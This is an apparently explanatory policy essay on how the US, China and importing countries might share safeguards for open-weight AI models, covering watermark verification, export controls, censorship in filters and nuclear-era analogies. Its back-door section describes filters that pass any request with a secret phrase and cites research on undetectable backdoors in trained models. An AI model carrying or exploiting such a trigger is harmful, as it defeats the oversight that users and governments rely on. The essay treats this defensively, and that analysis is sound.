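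Tighter control by the Chinese government could help or hinder shared tools. Only a few companies make the strongest Chinese models, so the government could require a durable watermark in all of them with a single order, which no voluntary scheme has achieved. It could also ban companies from publishing their models. That would reduce the spread of new capabilities, but existing models would stay in circulation without better safeguards, and foreign researchers would lose access to future models.

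### Four American proposals

American policy favours open models in principle. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in 2025, argues that they have strategic value because businesses and researchers around the world may build on them. Politicians and companies disagree about what to do when the best open models are Chinese.

**Bans on Chinese models.** In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and a bipartisan group proposed keeping it out of federal agencies. The best argument for a ban is that nobody can fully inspect a model's weights for hidden behaviour, so a defence ministry or power company shouldn't depend on a rival country's model. This is persuasive for sensitive systems, but a general ban would do little against misuse because a fraudster abroad can ignore it. It could also drive lawful users away from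 American hosts, which can add filters, and towards less careful ones.

**Export controls.** Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, and a company can't train a leading model without enough of them. Controls on chips can therefore delay a dangerous open model before it exists, while every other tool applies only afterwards. The Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and included chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. But the controls also make Beijing suspicious of everything else Washington proposes, and they encourage Chinese companies to publish weights.

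Controls on weights are harder to design. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the most powerful closed models but exempting published weights. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because there is little point in restricting a model when people can download one as good. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Supporters of controlling open weights can argue that publication is a government's last chance to act. But the US government can stop only American developers, and courts might treat publishing weights as speech, as some did with encryption code in the 1990s.

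A **safe harbour** would protect developers from some lawsuits if they took specified precautions, such as testing a deliberately weakened copy and building in a durable mark. The best argument for it is that it would reward safeguards that current marking laws mostly ignore, and small developers would know what is expected of them. Lawmakers would have to update the list of precautions as tests improved, or the law would protect companies for precautions that no longer work. Foreign developers would care about it only if American courts had jurisdiction over them or their customers asked them to comply.

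**Subsidised open models.** In 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models. Supporters argue that people will use open models anyway, so some of the best should come from developers who accept American rules. A funder could require filtered training data and a watermark from the start of training, because both safeguards are most durable when introduced then. The funding would not improve safety if the resulting model were too weak to attract users. A strong model would attract them, but it would also add to the number of capable models that cannot be recalled after release.

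The proposals can conflict. For example, a subsidy encourages the same publication that an export control would forbid. A ban on Chinese models would be less of a burden if American models were as good.

### Europe and other importing countries

Most countries get their best models from abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses countries that depend on foreign open models in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026). Europe has capable developers, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but the leading open language models come from elsewhere.

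A country that imports AI can lose access to a closed American model overnight, as the June order on Mythos showed. It can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it still depends on the supplier for new versions. If those stopped, the country's network defenders would have to rely on an older model while attackers elsewhere used newer ones.

These countries have reason to support shared tools that don't depend on goodwill from Washington or Beijing. A detector that runs on their own computers is more useful to them than one on a foreign company's server. They can also use their spending to encourage watermarking. If European governments bought services only from hosts whose open models carried a tested watermark, Chinese and American developers would have a commercial reason to add one. Such a rule would have to allow time, because no leading open model is known to meet it yet and public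 offices would otherwise lose access to the best models.

Smaller importers have less buying power, but they have knowledge that developers lack. Filters perform poorly in many African languages, for example, and only people who speak those languages can write good tests. A pooled fund for such tests would help hosts everywhere.

### Fear of back doors

A shared tool could contain a hidden fault. A detector might ignore pictures that contain a certain pattern, or a filter might pass any request that includes a secret phrase. A rival government could exploit the fault while everyone else trusted the tool.

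Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Public scrutiny has worked for cryptography. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that a random number generator in a US government standard could contain a back door. Leaked documents later strengthened the suspicion that the National Security Agency had put one there, and the government withdrew the generator in 2014. The agency also designed SHA-256, a hash function that C2PA records can use, yet software around the world relies on it because outsiders have studied it for 25 years without finding a serious weakness.

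Public code is less reassuring when the tool is a neural network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a back door that no practical amount of testing will find. For some simple types of network, inspecting the weights won't reveal it either.

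Governments can avoid this problem by sharing the specification and having each side train its own detector or filter. They can then run both on the same files and investigate any differences in the results. A back door in one would be unlikely to appear in the other, unless both were trained on the same poisoned data. Red-green text detectors avoid most of this problem because they only count tokens and a programmer can read every line of their code.

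### A filter can also censor

The two governments disagree about which content is harmful. China's 2024 basic security standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks. Some, such as discrimination and violations of privacy, are also concerns in other countries. Others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. The standard also requires developers to screen training data, so a Chinese data filter may remove political dissent along with instructions for violence. The American plan of 2025 directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship.

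The disagreement affects products that people already share. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, one of the better open filters, has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which its developers define as harmful falsehoods about governments, history and public figures. An American host can ignore that category and keep the others, because the filter's output includes a category for each text it flags. This wouldn't be possible if the output were only "safe" or "unsafe".

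Filters that follow a written policy separate the software from the rules even more clearly. But this also makes them useful to censors, who could write a policy against criticizing a minister and apply it to millions of posts. Sharing filters would add little to what Beijing can do, since China already has capable ones and anyone can download OpenAI's. It could matter more to a poorer government without an industry that builds them, and a treaty that declared a filter "safe" might make its use there look legitimate.

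Rival governments can avoid much of this by starting where their laws overlap. China and the United States both prohibit child abuse imagery, and Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries' cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had produced results. A joint test set for fraud would build on work their police already do together. It should be narrow enough to exclude political speech.

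### Whether anyone could check compliance

States seldom limit themselves without evidence that their rivals are doing the same. A watermark in a published model is unusually easy to check, because an inspector can download the weights without the rival government's permission.

Suppose a developer promises to detect at least 90% of its model's 200-token texts with no more than 1% false positives. An inspector generates 300 texts and fails the model if the detector finds fewer than 258 of them, or 86%. If the true rate is 90%, random variation has a standard deviation of

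√(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

so an honest developer fails only about 1% of the time. If the true rate is 80%, the model passes less than 1% of the time. The inspector should mix in human texts to measure false positives, and submit everything through ordinary accounts so that the developer can't treat the test specially.

The same test can't show how long the mark lasts. To check that, inspectors would have to fine-tune and merge copies of the model by an agreed procedure, which takes more work but still doesn't require sharing secrets. The test also can't show whether a government has kept an unmarked version for its own propaganda. An agreement could be limited to public releases.

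Other tools are harder to verify. Outsiders can send test prompts to a host's filter, but they can't see whether it is switched on for every customer. To confirm that a developer left certain documents out of its training data, an inspector would normally need to examine the data and follow the training, and few companies would let a rival government do either. Inspectors could instead test what the model knows before and after fine-tuning, a less complete check but one that companies are more likely to accept.

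### Fear that safety rules are meant to hold a rival back

Each side can see the other's safety proposals as a disguised attempt to hold it back. China has reason to be suspicious when Washington restricts its chips in the same week as it discusses shared risks. Bessent defended America's lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Americans can accuse Beijing of praising international rules to slow the United States. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

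If every new open model had to carry a watermark today, Chinese developers would do most of the extra testing and bear most of the loss in quality, while OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling closed models. Even a fair rule would therefore look like an American attempt to burden competitors.

Hedlin argues that agreement would be easier if both countries released frontier open models. Each would then bear some of the burden of a common safeguard, gain from the other's compliance, and have something to withhold if the other cheated. America, which now only has an interest in the result of the game between developers described earlier, would become a full player in it.

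The argument is reasonable about bargaining but leaves out the risk that an American frontier model with public weights could be misused, and nobody could recall it if the talks failed. A cautious version would release models only slightly ahead of the existing open ones and build in the proposed safeguards first. Amazon's Ergo and OpenAI's gpt-oss already give the United States some stake in open models, so the two countries could begin with models of that standard.

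Governments can also keep the burden small. Rules based on a model's measured ability rather than its country of origin are easier to defend as safety measures. Tools that cost little to add give less reason for suspicion than tests that delay a release by months.

### Accusations of free-riding

American companies complain that Chinese developers benefit from their research without funding the safety work. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek trained on its models' output. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's rivals to gpt-oss also lacked published safety evaluations, which added to the complaint. Chinese developers can answer that they give away their models, and that even Hugging Face needed one to investigate a break-in.

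Watermarks could help settle part of this dispute. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces that a statistical test can detect. A company could use these traces as evidence that a rival had copied from its model. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to mark their output, though any that rely on copying also have a reason to oppose a common standard.

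Free-riding on the tools themselves is less of a problem. If an American company pays for a filter and a Chinese host uses it for free, the company loses little and the host's users can do less harm abroad. Those who refuse to install the free tool are the ones who put others at risk. Governments should therefore worry more about getting every major developer to use the tools than about dividing the cost of development.

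### The nuclear lock

The United States applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union the basic design of *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone without authority from detonating a weapon. Safer Soviet weapons benefited America because an accidental or unauthorised explosion could have started a war. Early versions of the locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

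Governments can share watermarking methods and simple filters with rivals because they benefit when a rival uses them, and the rival can reproduce them from a description alone. More complex safeguards may not be suitable for sharing, because helping a rival train a large model with a built-in defence also teaches it how to train large models.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because Soviet leaders wanted to control their own weapons and so had every reason to install the lock, while someone who downloads a model to misuse it wants to remove the safeguard. Sharing a method with Beijing can persuade a Chinese developer to add a watermark, but it can't stop a hostile user from removing it.

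The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment may be a better model for the next step. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could support a treaty. An AI version would be far cheaper. Each country could nominate one small open-weight model with a watermark, and both could fine-tune, merge and quantize copies using the same procedure. Their institutes could then publish the detection rates side by side.
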